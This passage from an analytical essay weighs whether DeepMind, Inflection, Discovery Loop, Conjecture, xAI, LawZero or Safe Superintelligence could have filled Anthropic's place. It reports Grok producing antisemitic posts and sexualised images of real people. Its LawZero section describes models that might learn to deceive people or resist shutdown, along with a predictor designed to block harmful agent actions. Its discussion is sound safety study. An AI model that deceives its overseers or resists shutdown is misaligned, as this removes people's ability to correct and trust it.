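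Hassabis's threat to leave was weaker than it looked because DeepMind's employment contracts limited where people could work next. British courts will enforce a clause that keeps an employee from joining a competitor if they find it reasonable, whereas California, where OpenAI is based, bans such clauses almost entirely. Dominguez (2026), in *Google just funded the startup its 4 best people left to build*, argues that Anthropic exists partly because its founders could resign one day and set up a company the next. Dominguez writes a newsletter for entrepreneurs and gives no legal detail, but the general point seems right. If OpenAI had been a London company, the seven might have had to spend months apart, barred from competing, while OpenAI tried to win them back.

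Google also owned DeepMind's research. A researcher who resigned could take knowledge and skill, but not the code, the trained systems or the chips they ran on. DeepMind's founders saw their task as freeing an existing lab, so leaving all of this behind would have seemed to them like losing. Anthropic's founders helped build GPT-3 and left it at OpenAI. They wanted less from their old employer, so they could act without its help.

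Google's own need for AI grew throughout the negotiations. In 2017 DeepMind spent £200 million on staff and billed other Alphabet companies £54 million for services such as cooling data centres. Google might have been glad to share such an expensive lab, but it valued DeepMind mainly for what it might produce later. The founders' case for special governance rested on their claim that DeepMind was building a technology that would transform everything, and anyone who accepted that claim had a very strong reason not to give the lab away.

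They might have tried to enforce the Review Agreement in court. Hassabis understandably disliked the idea of a legal fight. He would have been suing the company that paid his staff and owned his computers, over a contract about a technology he had not yet invented.

Most of these obstacles came from trying to move an entire lab with its owner's permission. They would have mattered much less to a small group prepared to start from nothing. DeepMind's failure is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears about whether someone would have replaced Anthropic. It shows, unsurprisingly, that large companies do not give up AI labs willingly, but it gives little indication of how hard it would have been for seven or ten researchers in California to resign.

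### Hassabis's change of mind about governance

Hassabis spent years working on board seats and legal structures, but Mallaby reports that Hassabis now thinks governance structures do not deliver safety. One could dismiss this view because he failed to make DeepMind independent, and it is more comfortable for him to believe that independence would not have helped.

However, a fair amount of evidence supports his side. DeepMind's first oversight board met once. OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman in 2023, and he was back within days. DeepMind's founders also sold the company on the condition that nobody use its technology for military purposes. In April 2026 Google signed a deal that allows the Pentagon to use its technology, and several employees have publicly said they resigned over it, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). Whatever the exact terms of the two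 agreements, the Pentagon deal is very different from what Hassabis asked for in 2014.

But none of these cases tests what he proposed. A board on which Google held three of nine seats, with funding committed for ten years, would have been much harder to ignore than an advisory panel. The proposal failed because Google would not agree to it. We can conclude from this that owners rarely give up control of a valuable company, but the structure might have worked if Google had accepted it.

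The alternative to relying on structures is to rely on the right person being in charge, but that person can step aside. In August 2026 Hassabis stopped running Google DeepMind and became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over and now reports to Pichai (Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*). Hassabis told colleagues that he felt AGI was "close at hand" and wanted time to "help influence what is to come to the best of my ability". He may well have more influence this way. But if safety at DeepMind depended on his day-to-day control, DeepMind lost that protection at about the time he thought it would matter most.

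### Google's refusal and Anthropic's absence

An independent DeepMind might seem like a candidate to replace Anthropic. Its founders worried about AI, no one could match its research record in 2018, and it had a plan for governing itself. The question is whether DeepMind would have become independent of Google if Anthropic had never existed.

Google would almost certainly have kept DeepMind even if Anthropic had never been founded. It ended the talks in April 2021, four months after Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and a month before they announced their first funding, but its reasons were much older. It had spent a great deal on DeepMind and staked its future on AI, and Pichai had been objecting since 2016.

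DeepMind probably would not have had another chance to leave later. In April 2023, after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI lab, to "significantly accelerate" progress (Alba and Love, 2023, *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*). The Wikipedia article *Google DeepMind* treats the merger as the end of DeepMind's struggle for autonomy. The pressure on Google came mainly from OpenAI, which would still have existed without Anthropic. Anthropic may have affected the timing, if Mallaby is right that a false rumour about its plans made OpenAI hurry. Without the rumour, ChatGPT might have come somewhat later, and DeepMind might have stayed a separate unit for longer. But Google had already refused to let DeepMind go when Google was under much less pressure.

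Anthropic may have had a place to fill partly because Project Mario failed. If Google had honoured the 2018 term sheet, there would have been an independent, well-funded lab by 2020 whose founders often talked about the dangers of AGI, and unhappy researchers at OpenAI could have applied to work there. Some of the seven might have gone, though others might have stayed away because they did not want to move to London, wanted to run things themselves, or distrusted Hassabis as OpenAI's founders had.

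The attempt is good evidence that people other than a few at OpenAI wanted a safer kind of AI company, and that investors were willing to back one with large sums several years before Anthropic. It is not an example of a lab that would have appeared in Anthropic's absence, and a calculation of how often people start safety-motivated labs should not count it.

### Games, proteins and language models

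To fill Anthropic's place, DeepMind would have had to train leading language models, and in 2018 it was far from obvious that it wanted to. Hassabis had come to AI through chess, video games and neuroscience. DeepMind was best known for reinforcement learning, the method behind AlphaGo, in which a program starts out knowing little more than the rules of its environment and improves by trial, error and reward. In December 2018 another DeepMind program, AlphaFold, beat its competitors at predicting the shapes of proteins. OpenAI released GPT-3 a year and a half later, so an independent DeepMind would have had to choose its direction before most people knew how well language models would work.

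*Book review*, a LessWrong post on Mallaby's history, points to a tension in Hassabis, who thinks of himself as a pure scientist trying to understand reality but also wants to play a pivotal part in the arrival of machine intelligence. The first aim would have given him good reasons to keep working on proteins, while the second would have required him to follow whatever method seemed to be getting closest to AGI.

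DeepMind's work in these years suggests that it would have followed other labs into language models without being forced to. It trained Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, at the end of 2020, while it was still in talks with Google and two years before ChatGPT. In 2022 it published Chinchilla, a smaller model that did better because DeepMind had trained it on much more text, and this result changed how other labs built their models. That year it also described Sparrow, a chatbot that it trained to follow a set of rules and never released to the public.

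It does look like the work of a lab in no hurry to sell them. Fortune (2026) reports a sense that science is now less of a priority at Google DeepMind than it was just before ChatGPT. The push towards products seems to have come largely from Google after 2022, and a DeepMind outside Google would have escaped it. But it would also have lost the support that let it be patient. Gopher ran on Google's chips. Hassabis told Axios at Davos that he felt no immediate pressure to make "knee-jerk decisions" about earning money, and he could say so because Google's other businesses were funding the lab.

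An independent DeepMind would have needed to earn money or find another rich partner. It might have sold medical software or discovered drugs. Hassabis did start a drug-discovery company, Isomorphic Labs, which was spun out of DeepMind in 2021 but stayed within Alphabet. Google was evidently willing to let part of DeepMind become its own company, provided that Alphabet kept it. An independent DeepMind might also have turned to chatbots once ChatGPT showed how much people would pay for them. It would then have resembled OpenAI and Anthropic more than its founders intended.

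So DeepMind would probably have trained large language models, and probably good ones. It is much less certain that $15 billion would have kept it at the frontier. Mallaby told Axios that the big surprise was how effectively "Google plus Demis" fought back against OpenAI, and it is hard to separate Google's contribution from Hassabis's.

### Inflection, and what became of Suleyman and Hoffman

Two of the people behind Project Mario, Suleyman and Hoffman, founded an independent AI lab in 2022, less than a year after the talks with Google ended. They started the company, Inflection AI, with Karén Simonyan, a former DeepMind researcher. Unlike DeepMind, it had no parent company whose approval it needed to be independent. It was a public benefit corporation, as Anthropic is.

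Inflection, founded a year after Anthropic by people from the same circle, came close to the leading models in about two years, which bears directly on whether a replacement could have reached the frontier. It raised $1.3 billion in 2023 from Microsoft, the chipmaker Nvidia, Hoffman, Bill Gates and Eric Schmidt, who had also invested in Anthropic. Its chatbot, Pi, was meant to be a kind and supportive companion. By March 2024 the company reported that its newest model came close to OpenAI's GPT-4.

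That same month, Microsoft hired Suleyman and most of Inflection's staff without buying the company, and put Suleyman in charge of a new division called Microsoft AI. The remaining company turned to selling AI services to businesses. Inflection had in effect given up its independence after about two years, compared with less than four for DeepMind.

Whether Inflection was a safety-motivated lab is debatable, but it falls just short of the definition used for the other labs here. Suleyman had pushed for ethical oversight at DeepMind and published a book in 2023 about the difficulty of containing AI, and Inflection promised to build its systems carefully. But its founders' main stated reason for starting it was to give everybody a personal AI, not the danger of the technology.

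Inflection would have existed with or without Anthropic, but it might have done better if Anthropic had not existed. Amazon and Google committed up to $6 billion to Anthropic in 2023, to be paid in stages. Without Anthropic, both companies would still have wanted a stake in a leading lab that Microsoft did not control, and some of the researchers who joined Anthropic would have been looking for work. Microsoft had already invested in Inflection, which would have made it an awkward choice for Amazon or Google, and more money would not necessarily have made people want Pi. Still, it seems wrong to assume that every lab that failed in the real world would also have failed with one fewer competitor.

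If Inflection had taken over part of Anthropic's place, it would have done so as a frontier developer, since it was never known for publishing safety research. Because it was built around a friendly chatbot, it would have been under pressure to attract users from the start. It is a plausible example of a replacement that passes the tests of existence and timing and comes close on reach, but behaves rather differently from Anthropic.

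### Discovery Loop

On 5 August 2026, the day before Axios reported on Google's change of leadership, four eminent Google engineers left to start a company. Jeff Dean had been at Google for 27 years and was chief scientist of Google DeepMind. Sanjay Ghemawat had built much of Google's computing infrastructure with Dean, Quoc Le had helped found Google Brain, and Oriol Vinyals was a technical lead on Gemini, Google's main family of models. Their company, Discovery Loop, is a public benefit corporation and on the surface resembles the spinout that DeepMind sought but never got.

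In Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai wrote that the company was excited to support Dean, and Alphabet invested in the new firm. Dominguez reports that Alphabet is also supplying the firm's computing power for at least the first year. Google had refused to let DeepMind leave in 2021, but five years later it was funding a group of departing engineers. It probably treated the two cases differently because Dean's group left Gemini, the research and nearly all of the staff behind, and because Google got a stake in the new firm.

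Discovery Loop has not listed safety among its purposes. Its website describes its mission as building AI that can automatically solve important problems in machine learning, science and engineering. The company wants to automate the cycle in which a researcher proposes an experiment, runs it, studies the result and tries again. Dean's August announcement, which Jacobs reprinted in *Radical Reads* for one of the company's investors, gives the same aim. *Our Seed Round* (Dean, 2026), a post of 2 December, also gives this aim, and states the public benefit as to "bring the benefits of science and technology to the world much faster". The company comes closest to addressing safety when it hopes that its systems will be a "deeply positive, empowering force for humanity" and includes "securing cyberspace" in a list of engineering challenges.

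Discovery Loop's founders did not give the danger of AI as a main reason for starting it, so it is not a safety-motivated lab. They may well care about safety and have chosen to talk about something else. Geoffrey Hinton, who has spent the past few years warning about AI, is one of its more than 200 individual investors. But the lab has chosen to begin by automating machine learning research, which many people who worry about AI consider one of the riskier things to speed up. Dean reports that it has already run more than 5,000 automated improvement loops on its own models and infrastructure.

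The company shows that a public benefit corporation need not be founded for safety. The law requires a stated public purpose, and faster science qualifies. The company also suggests that eminent researchers who leave a technology giant during a period of unrest may have reasons other than worry. Google had plenty of unrest in 2026, including the resignations over the Pentagon deal, but according to Axios, Dean's stated reason for leaving a public company was to have more freedom to pursue scientific discoveries.

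Discovery Loop does show how easily the right people can now raise money. It closed a first round of $1.2 billion within four months, nearly ten times what Anthropic raised in 2021, and had 43 staff by December. A slide in its investor pitch listed people who had worked in its founders' teams at Google and later started companies, including founders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence. The people who could plausibly found a frontier lab were never only at OpenAI, and many of them had worked at Google.

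Despite Dean's choice, someone at Google might have founded a safety-motivated lab if Anthropic had not existed. By 2026 anyone there who wanted to work for such a lab could join Anthropic. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel prize with Hassabis for AlphaFold, did so that summer. He has not said publicly why he left Google, but Fortune attributes the hire partly to Anthropic's plans in biology. Because people who join an existing lab do not need to start one, those who founded labs after 2021 are partly the people Anthropic did not attract.

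## Conjecture, xAI and LawZero, three other labs founded on safety grounds

People worried about AI kept founding labs after 2021, although they could have tried to join Anthropic. Connor Leahy and two colleagues started Conjecture in London in 2022, Elon Musk launched xAI in 2023, and Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning AI researcher, set up LawZero in Montreal in 2025. These labs existed alongside Anthropic, so none took its place. But each had part of what a replacement would have needed, and some might have grown larger if Anthropic had not competed for the same staff and money.

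Conjecture and LawZero are also useful evidence because their founders had never worked at DeepMind or OpenAI. The earlier safety-motivated labs all came from one small circle, so it was hard to tell whether people outside it would also found such labs.

### Conjecture

Leahy founded Conjecture with Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour. Leahy and Black came from EleutherAI, a group of volunteers who gathered on the chat service Discord in July 2020 to build an open copy of GPT-3. Leahy had tried to copy GPT-2 as a student, and later admitted that his version was much weaker than he had first claimed. In February 2022 EleutherAI released GPT-NeoX, a language model with 20 billion parameters, which it believed was the largest that anyone could freely download. GPT-3, released almost two years earlier, had 175 billion. So Conjecture's founders knew how to train large language models, but at about a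 ninth of the size that Anthropic's founders had managed. Alfour had run a company of more than thirty people that developed software for a cryptocurrency.

Conjecture announced its launch on 8 April 2022 (Conjecture, 2022), about a year after Anthropic announced its first funding. It expected AGI to come soon, from scaling up current methods. It said its research overlapped with Anthropic's, particularly on mechanistic interpretability, but that it wanted to put more emphasis on the theory of alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to want what people want. It chose to be a for-profit company because investment could grow faster than donations and the founders could pick investors who supported the mission. The founders kept complete control of the company.

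Conjecture thought it could do useful safety research while staying behind the frontier, whereas Anthropic's founders had concluded that such research needed a lab at the frontier. Conjecture planned to study state-of-the-art models "without pushing the capabilities frontier". A footnote to the version on the forum LessWrong, *We Are Conjecture, A New Alignment Research Startup*, adds that Conjecture's founders did not think they would need to push the frontier to make a profit.

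Conjecture's early backers included the Stripe founders Patrick and John Collison, the former OpenAI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Daniel Gross, who later co-founded Safe Superintelligence, and Sam Bankman-Fried, who led Anthropic's $580 million round that same month. Conjecture raised roughly $10 million in all of 2022.

Conjecture's *A Retrospective After 8 Months of Work* describes a company of three founders and five early employees that spent its first months hiring, building infrastructure, trying out research agendas, running an incubator for independent researchers and writing a policy on keeping dangerous findings secret. It soon had more than twenty staff. Some alignment researchers thought it had grown too fast for a company with so little to show, and Conjecture's leaders accepted that their research output had been weak. That may slightly understate their contribution, because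 Lee Sharkey and others there did early work on sparse autoencoders, a method for splitting a neural network's activity into pieces that a person can interpret. Anthropic later relied heavily on the method.

Sharkey and many of the other interpretability researchers left after Conjecture changed direction at the end of 2022 to pursue "cognitive emulation". *2 Years* (Leahy, 2024) explains that Conjecture planned to break a mental task into simple steps like those a person would take, build a combination of language model and ordinary software that performed each step reliably, and join the steps together. If a company wanted AI to approve invoices, for example, an ordinary language model might read the invoice and answer yes or no, and nobody could be sure how it had decided. A cognitive emulation would find the supplier, look up the contract, compare the amounts and flag any difference,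 and a person could check each step.

Leahy wrote that Conjecture was now "all in" on this approach, and that a system which could do a task once could repeat it indefinitely without fault. He gave no measurements to support this. He acknowledged that most of what the company tried in its first two years had not worked. Conjecture had about 20 staff and its first business customers. By December, *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (Leahy and Alfour, 2024) had widened the idea into a general plan for building software. Conjecture later offered a product called *Tactics*, which it described as "Programming for the AI Era", and was still looking for partners. In March 2026 Leahy announced that the project was ending. He became US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns to prevent human extinction from superintelligence.

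If Anthropic had never existed, Conjecture would probably have raised more money. Bankman-Fried would have had several hundred million dollars to invest elsewhere, and even a tenth of Anthropic's round was nearly six times what Conjecture raised that year. Conjecture might also have hired interpretability researchers who went to Anthropic.

There are reasons to doubt that this would have changed much. Conjecture tried to raise a larger sum from effective altruist funders in 2022 and mostly failed. They seem to have turned it down mainly because they doubted its research and its leaders, and Anthropic's absence would not have removed those doubts. An investor with $500 million to invest elsewhere would also have wanted a team that had trained a model like GPT-3 and would train a larger one, which Conjecture had promised not to do. Some critics expected it to break that promise once its investors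 grew impatient, but Leahy became more opposed to building frontier models over time. He signed the March 2023 open letter that called on labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

Of the four tests, Conjecture easily passes existence. Its founders were outsiders, although they read the same forums as the earlier founders and had learned their trade by copying OpenAI's models. It also does well on timing, since it started only about a year after Anthropic. It fails on reach, largely by choice. Its record on conduct is mixed. It published safety research for a while and pushed for much stricter regulation than Anthropic did, but its secrecy policy let outsiders see only part of its work. Without Anthropic, it might have become a respected institute of perhaps a hundred people, which would have replaced some of Anthropic's research but not its role as a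 frontier developer.

### xAI

Musk had the money that Conjecture lacked. He had also worried about AI for longer than almost any other founder, and xAI was the second lab he helped start because of that worry. In March 2023 he signed the same open letter as Leahy and incorporated xAI.

Musk explained the apparent contradiction much as Altman had in 2015. When he introduced xAI in July 2023, he said that he would pause the development of superintelligence if he could, but that this did not seem realistic, so he would try to build it well. He had described an unusual approach to doing so in a television interview that April, saying that an AI that cared about understanding the universe would be unlikely to wipe out humanity, because people are an interesting part of it. He said this might be the best path to safety.

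The theory has an obvious weakness, since scientists find mice interesting and still harm them in experiments. Musk also had other motives, including his quarrel with OpenAI and his complaint that its models were too politically correct. Still, he gave the danger of AI as a main reason for founding xAI, and he took on Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, as an adviser. By the definition used for the other labs, xAI was a safety-motivated lab when it started. It was also a public benefit corporation, though it had quietly dropped that status by May 2024.

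Money got xAI to the frontier very quickly. Musk's eleven co-founders came from places such as DeepMind, OpenAI, Google and the University of Toronto, and they released a first version of Grok, xAI's chatbot, within four months of the company's launch. In 2024 xAI raised $12 billion and built a data centre in Memphis with 100,000 GPUs. Grok 4 led several of the best-known benchmarks when it came out in July 2025, two years after xAI's launch, whereas OpenAI had needed four and a half years to produce GPT-3. A company founded in 2023 could still catch up if it had billions of dollars and a founder whom investors would back in almost any venture.

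xAI did not do nearly as well on safety. It published a draft frontier safety framework in February 2025, missed its own deadline for the final version, and finished it in August. It released Grok 4 without the safety report that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had made customary, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised it publicly for this. A report followed about six weeks later. Just before Grok 4 came out, Grok had posted antisemitic messages on Musk's social network X and praised Hitler. Around the start of 2026 it was producing sexualised images of real people at users' request, which led regulators in several countries to investigate. xAI has published very little safety research of the kind Anthropic is known for.

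In August 2024 Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, said that California should probably pass the AI safety bill SB 1047. On that bill he was at least as friendly to regulation as Anthropic was, so a lab that behaves badly in one of Anthropic's roles would not necessarily behave badly in all of them.

The founding team did not last. Igor Babuschkin, one of the eleven, left in August 2025 to start a fund that would support AI safety research, among other things. On 2 February 2026 SpaceX bought xAI in an all-stock deal that, according to The Next Web (2026), valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion. Tony Wu announced his departure eight days later, and Jimmy Ba resigned within a day of Wu, reportedly amid tension over demands to improve the models. Business Chief's *Elon Musk's xAI* notes that Ba had overseen research, safety and sales to businesses, so xAI lost both its head of research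 and its most senior person on safety when he left.

Musk reorganised the company that week into four groups, none of them for safety. They covered the chatbot, coding, video, and Macrohard, a project to run a software company with AI agents. He told staff that "what matters is velocity and acceleration", according to Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026). A month later only two of the co-founders were left, and Musk admitted that xAI "wasn't built right" and said he was rebuilding it from the ground up (Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain*). Those two, Manuel Kroiss and Ross Nordeen, had left by the end of March. By May a SpaceX executive, Michael Nicolls, was in charge, according to Wayt (2026), in *SpaceX and xAI*. Outside estimates that spring put xAI's models three to seven months behind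 the best.

Unlike DeepMind and Inflection, which gave up their independence to larger companies, xAI answered to the same person before and after its merger with SpaceX, because Musk controlled both companies. The merger mostly shows how much money even a very rich founder needed. xAI had been burning cash on computing power, and SpaceX, with its trillion-dollar valuation, could raise more.

xAI passes on existence, and Musk would almost certainly have founded it without Anthropic, since he was reacting to OpenAI and Google. It started two years later than Anthropic, which is respectable, and for a while it passed on reach as well. It fails on conduct, apart from Musk's support for SB 1047. Some safety researchers might have joined xAI if Anthropic had not been there to hire them, and they might have improved it. But they would have been working for Musk, who could replace all of them, and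 in the end not one of the people who founded the lab with him stayed for three full years.

xAI also adds nothing to the number of labs in a world without Anthropic, because it exists in both worlds. It could have replaced Anthropic only by behaving differently from how it behaved, and it is hard to see why Anthropic's absence would have made Musk more patient or more interested in publishing safety research.

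### LawZero

Bengio spent most of his career helping to develop the methods behind today's AI. Patriquin (2026), in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, dates his change of mind to early 2023, when he tried ChatGPT and was both impressed and worried by how quickly it had mastered language. He launched LawZero as a nonprofit in June 2025, more than two years later.

LawZero is trying to build what Bengio calls a Scientist AI. Most labs now sell agents, AI systems that pursue a goal by taking actions such as writing code or sending emails. Bengio thinks a very capable agent might develop goals nobody gave it, so he wants an AI that only predicts. LawZero's underlying idea is that understanding, however deep, can be separated from any preference about how the world turns out.

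LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes how this should work. According to the paper, the problem is that labs first train AI to imitate human writing and then reward it for answers people like. A model might pick up human drives from the writing, or the rewards might train it to seek approval, and either could eventually lead it to deceive people or resist being shut down.

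The Scientist AI's training differs in two ways. It learns to treat "someone claimed that X" as a different fact from "X is true". A model that imitates text, when trained on a drug company's statement that a new medicine is safe, learns to produce similar statements. The Scientist AI should instead record that the company made the statement and work out what best explains it, which might be that the medicine is safe or that the company wants to sell it.

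The other difference is that training never rewards the AI for what happens as a result of its answers, a property LawZero calls consequence invariance. Suppose an AI publicly predicts that a bank will fail, frightened customers withdraw their money, and the bank fails. If trainers reward the AI for being right, it has an incentive to cause the things it predicts. LawZero's training removes this incentive by scoring only how well the AI's hypotheses explain the evidence.

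In July 2026, a LawZero team led by Bengio released the lab's main result, a mathematical argument that this training is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor if certain conditions hold. To do serious harm, the predictor would have to give many misleading answers serving the same end. Training penalises each misleading answer and, LawZero argues, does nothing to coordinate them. As a crude illustration, suppose that random error makes any one answer misleading in the required way one time in ten, and that a harmful plan needs twenty such answers. If the errors are independent, this happens once in $10^{20}$ attempts. The calculation doesn't hold if something in training links the errors, so the argument depends almost entirely on LawZero being right that training doesn't coordinate them.

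LawZero acknowledges that its argument covers only the danger that the predictor itself develops hidden goals, not misuse, honest mistakes, or larger agents built on top of the predictor. It is now researching such agents and has proposed experiments to test the argument's assumptions. LawZero has a promising design and a formal argument, but it has not yet shown that a Scientist AI can match the best ordinary models.

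In the meantime, LawZero sees the design mainly as a guard for other companies' agents. SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025) explains that the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that an agent's next action will cause harm and block the action if that probability exceeds a threshold. This is a sensible use for a system that does not act, but it means LawZero needs others to build the frontier agents and agree to use the guard. A company that had already put safety first would be the most likely customer, so LawZero might well be less useful in a world without Anthropic.

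LawZero has far less money than a frontier lab. It began with 15 researchers and nearly $30 million, which Bengio expected to last about 18 months, or until roughly December 2026. Anthropic has committed to spend $70 billion on computing within twelve months, or about $30 million every four hours. LawZero has since announced a grant from the Gates Foundation (LawZero, 2025) and a donation of computing resources from Nvidia (LawZero, 2026), and it now has about 30 staff.

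Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025) names four of LawZero's first donors: Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute. Schmidt Sciences belongs to Eric Schmidt and his wife, most of Open Philanthropy's money came from Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, and Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute. All four donors are therefore tied to investors in Anthropic's first round. Bengio may be fairly independent of the people who founded the earlier labs (though OpenAI's launch announcement listed him as an adviser), but his lab's funders are not. Scientists worried about AI seem to come from many places, but only a handful of rich people have been willing to fund them.

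LawZero is another lab founded on safety grounds, and it is better evidence than xAI that new people keep arriving at the same worry. However, it was founded four years after Anthropic, and it lacks Anthropic's reach because it is not trying to build frontier models as other labs understand them. It may be more cautious than Anthropic, since it publishes its safety research and has no shareholders, but that caution has not yet been tested by an offer of billions of dollars to move faster. LawZero could have taken over some of Anthropic's research and hired a few dozen worried researchers, but it does not intend to sell a leading model, so it could not have shown other labs how a careful company does so.

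### Motive, money and frontier skill

Conjecture and LawZero had founders who took the danger of AI very seriously, and neither built frontier models. xAI did build them, but safety had little visible effect on how the company operated. Three cases are too few to prove anything, but there is a straightforward reason to expect that founders who take the danger more seriously will find it harder to raise the money for a frontier lab. Someone who thinks frontier AI could kill everyone will usually be reluctant to build it, and investors who put in billions of dollars will usually want a leading model in return.

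Anthropic's founders got around this problem with their argument for building at the frontier, which gave worried researchers a reason to build powerful models and gave investors a company that might one day make money. The argument might be wrong, and Leahy came to think that nobody should build such systems. But a group would have had to believe something like it to fill Anthropic's place, and most people who are worried about AI do not believe it.

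Anthropic's founders also had the skill to train frontier models, which in 2021 was probably harder to find than the money. EleutherAI's volunteers were still well short of GPT-3 in 2022, and Bengio's lab, LawZero, chose a different problem. Musk could hire people with the right experience, but he hired them from several places into a company he controlled, and all eleven of his xAI cofounders left in less than three years. Anthropic's seven founders had already worked together for years and still run the company, although a trust can appoint most of its board.

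Anthropic's founders also benefited from starting in 2021, before the cost of reaching the frontier rose so far. By 2024 xAI was raising $6 billion at a time. An equally skilled group with the same concern about safety that waited until after ChatGPT would have needed a billionaire or a technology giant almost from the beginning, and would have had to accept whatever conditions came with the money. Inflection started early enough and had both skill and rich backers, but safety was not its founders' main motive.

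Anthropic may be part of the reason other labs lacked a safety motive, frontier skill or enough money. Researchers who had frontier skill and worried about safety were the people most likely to take a job there, and investors who wanted a careful frontier lab could buy its shares. If Anthropic had not existed, some of those people and some of that money would have been available to Leahy, to Bengio or to someone who never founded a lab. The record since 2021 therefore probably makes the combination look rarer than it would have been without Anthropic. Even with Anthropic hiring, Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever founded in 2024 after leaving OpenAI, had a safety motive, frontier skill and a billion dollars that same year.

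## Safe Superintelligence, the closest later parallel

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, left the company in May 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) a month later. SSI resembles Anthropic more closely than any other lab started since 2021. In both cases, a senior OpenAI researcher who worried about safety stopped trusting Sam Altman, left, and found investors willing to fund large models. People asked which lab would have replaced Anthropic would probably name SSI first.

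Safe Superintelligence would have been an awkward replacement, though, because it was founded three and a half years after Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and still has not released anything.

### Sutskever's break with Altman

Sutskever had the frontier skill that Conjecture's founders lacked. He and another graduate student built AlexNet, an image-recognition program, with Geoffrey Hinton. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) explains that AlexNet showed how researchers could use GPUs to scale up neural networks. Google hired all three in the deal that convinced Hassabis that DeepMind had to sell. Sutskever later contributed to the GPT models at OpenAI.

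By 2023 Sutskever was working mainly on safety. That year he and a colleague, Jan Leike, wrote a blog post predicting that AI more intelligent than people could arrive within a decade. They warned that it might not be friendly and called for research into controlling it, according to Firstpost. The two led OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on the safety of future models. In 2026 Sutskever testified at the trial of Musk's lawsuit that this had been the most important work at OpenAI "for the long term" (WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*).

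Sutskever also testified that he had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year before the board did so in November 2023. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) describes a 52-page document he wrote at the board's request. In it he alleged a "consistent pattern of lying" and accused Altman of pitting executives against one another. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, had discussed Altman's removal with Sutskever "for a long time". Bloomberg Government reports that she told the court Altman had undermined her and did not always tell the truth. Altman rejects this description and testified that he is an honest and trustworthy businessperson.

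Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman, said the process began when Sutskever came to her with his concerns. She told the court there was "no one single cause", but a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*).

Soon after the dismissal, Microsoft proposed to take Altman, Greg Brockman and other employees into a new subsidiary, which could have left OpenAI's board with little to oversee. Sutskever was offline for most of that weekend and did not know about the proposal at first. He then changed sides and signed a letter supporting Altman's return, because he thought the company would otherwise be destroyed. Altman returned within days, and Toner and another director, Tasha McCauley, lost their seats. Sutskever has since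 criticised the rest of the board for rushing, being inexperienced and following poor legal advice.

He left the following May. OpenAI disbanded the superalignment team shortly afterwards, and Leike publicly criticised the company's safety practices and moved to Anthropic, as TechPowerUp notes.

Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) describes the quarrel as ideological, with Sutskever defending a cautious nonprofit against Altman's wish for profit and speed. Sutskever's testimony does not fit this account very well. He said that becoming a for-profit company had been the consensus at OpenAI, because "if there's no funding, there is no big computer". He objected instead to an environment in which executives did not have correct information, because he thought nobody could reach a grand goal such as safe AGI that way.

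Amodei gives a similar account of his own departure, denying that he left over commercialisation and talking about trust. Worry about AI probably made each man's distrust of Altman matter far more than an ordinary quarrel at work would have, but it's unclear whether either would have left over that worry alone.

### The plan to release nothing

Sutskever's co-founders were Daniel Gross, who had led AI projects at Apple, and Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI. They set up offices in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv. In their founding statement, on Safe Superintelligence's website, they called building safe superintelligence "the most important technical problem of our time" and promised "one goal and one product". The company would sell nothing before reaching that goal. Sutskever said he meant safe "like nuclear safety", as opposed to the content moderation that internet companies call trust and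 safety (GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?*).

The founders called this a "straight shot". A lab that sells a chatbot has to keep improving it, answer customers and match rivals' launches, which takes researchers away from harder problems. Sutskever had watched this happen at OpenAI. SSI's founders reasoned that if the company had no products, commercial pressure could not push it into releasing something before it was ready.

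In the same statement, however, SSI promises to make its systems more capable "as fast as possible", on the condition that safety stays ahead. Nobody outside the company can check whether it does, because SSI publishes neither its methods nor its results. Keeping a system private until it is superintelligent is also dangerous, because its first contact with the world would come when mistakes could do the most harm. Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, have found many of their models' faults by letting millions of people use the models.

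Sutskever seems to have partly accepted this objection. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025, he said that even a straight shot would involve releasing the system gradually, and that there was value in having powerful AI out in the world. He compared the superintelligence he had in mind to a very bright fifteen-year-old. As the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 explains in *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), such a teenager has to learn to be a doctor or a programmer, but can do so on the job. Sutskever thought current models were much worse than people at this, because they need enormous amounts of data to learn what a person picks up from a few examples. He expected progress to depend on new ideas again, after five years in which labs had mostly made models bigger.

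Sutskever's technical view makes SSI's original plan hard to carry out. If the system is supposed to learn by doing real work, SSI has to deploy it before it is superintelligent, and the company will then have users. He did not announce a product in the interview, and he estimated that systems that learn like people and go on to surpass them are five to twenty years away. But if SSI ends up deploying its models in stages and studying what happens, it will be working much more like Anthropic than its founding statement suggests.

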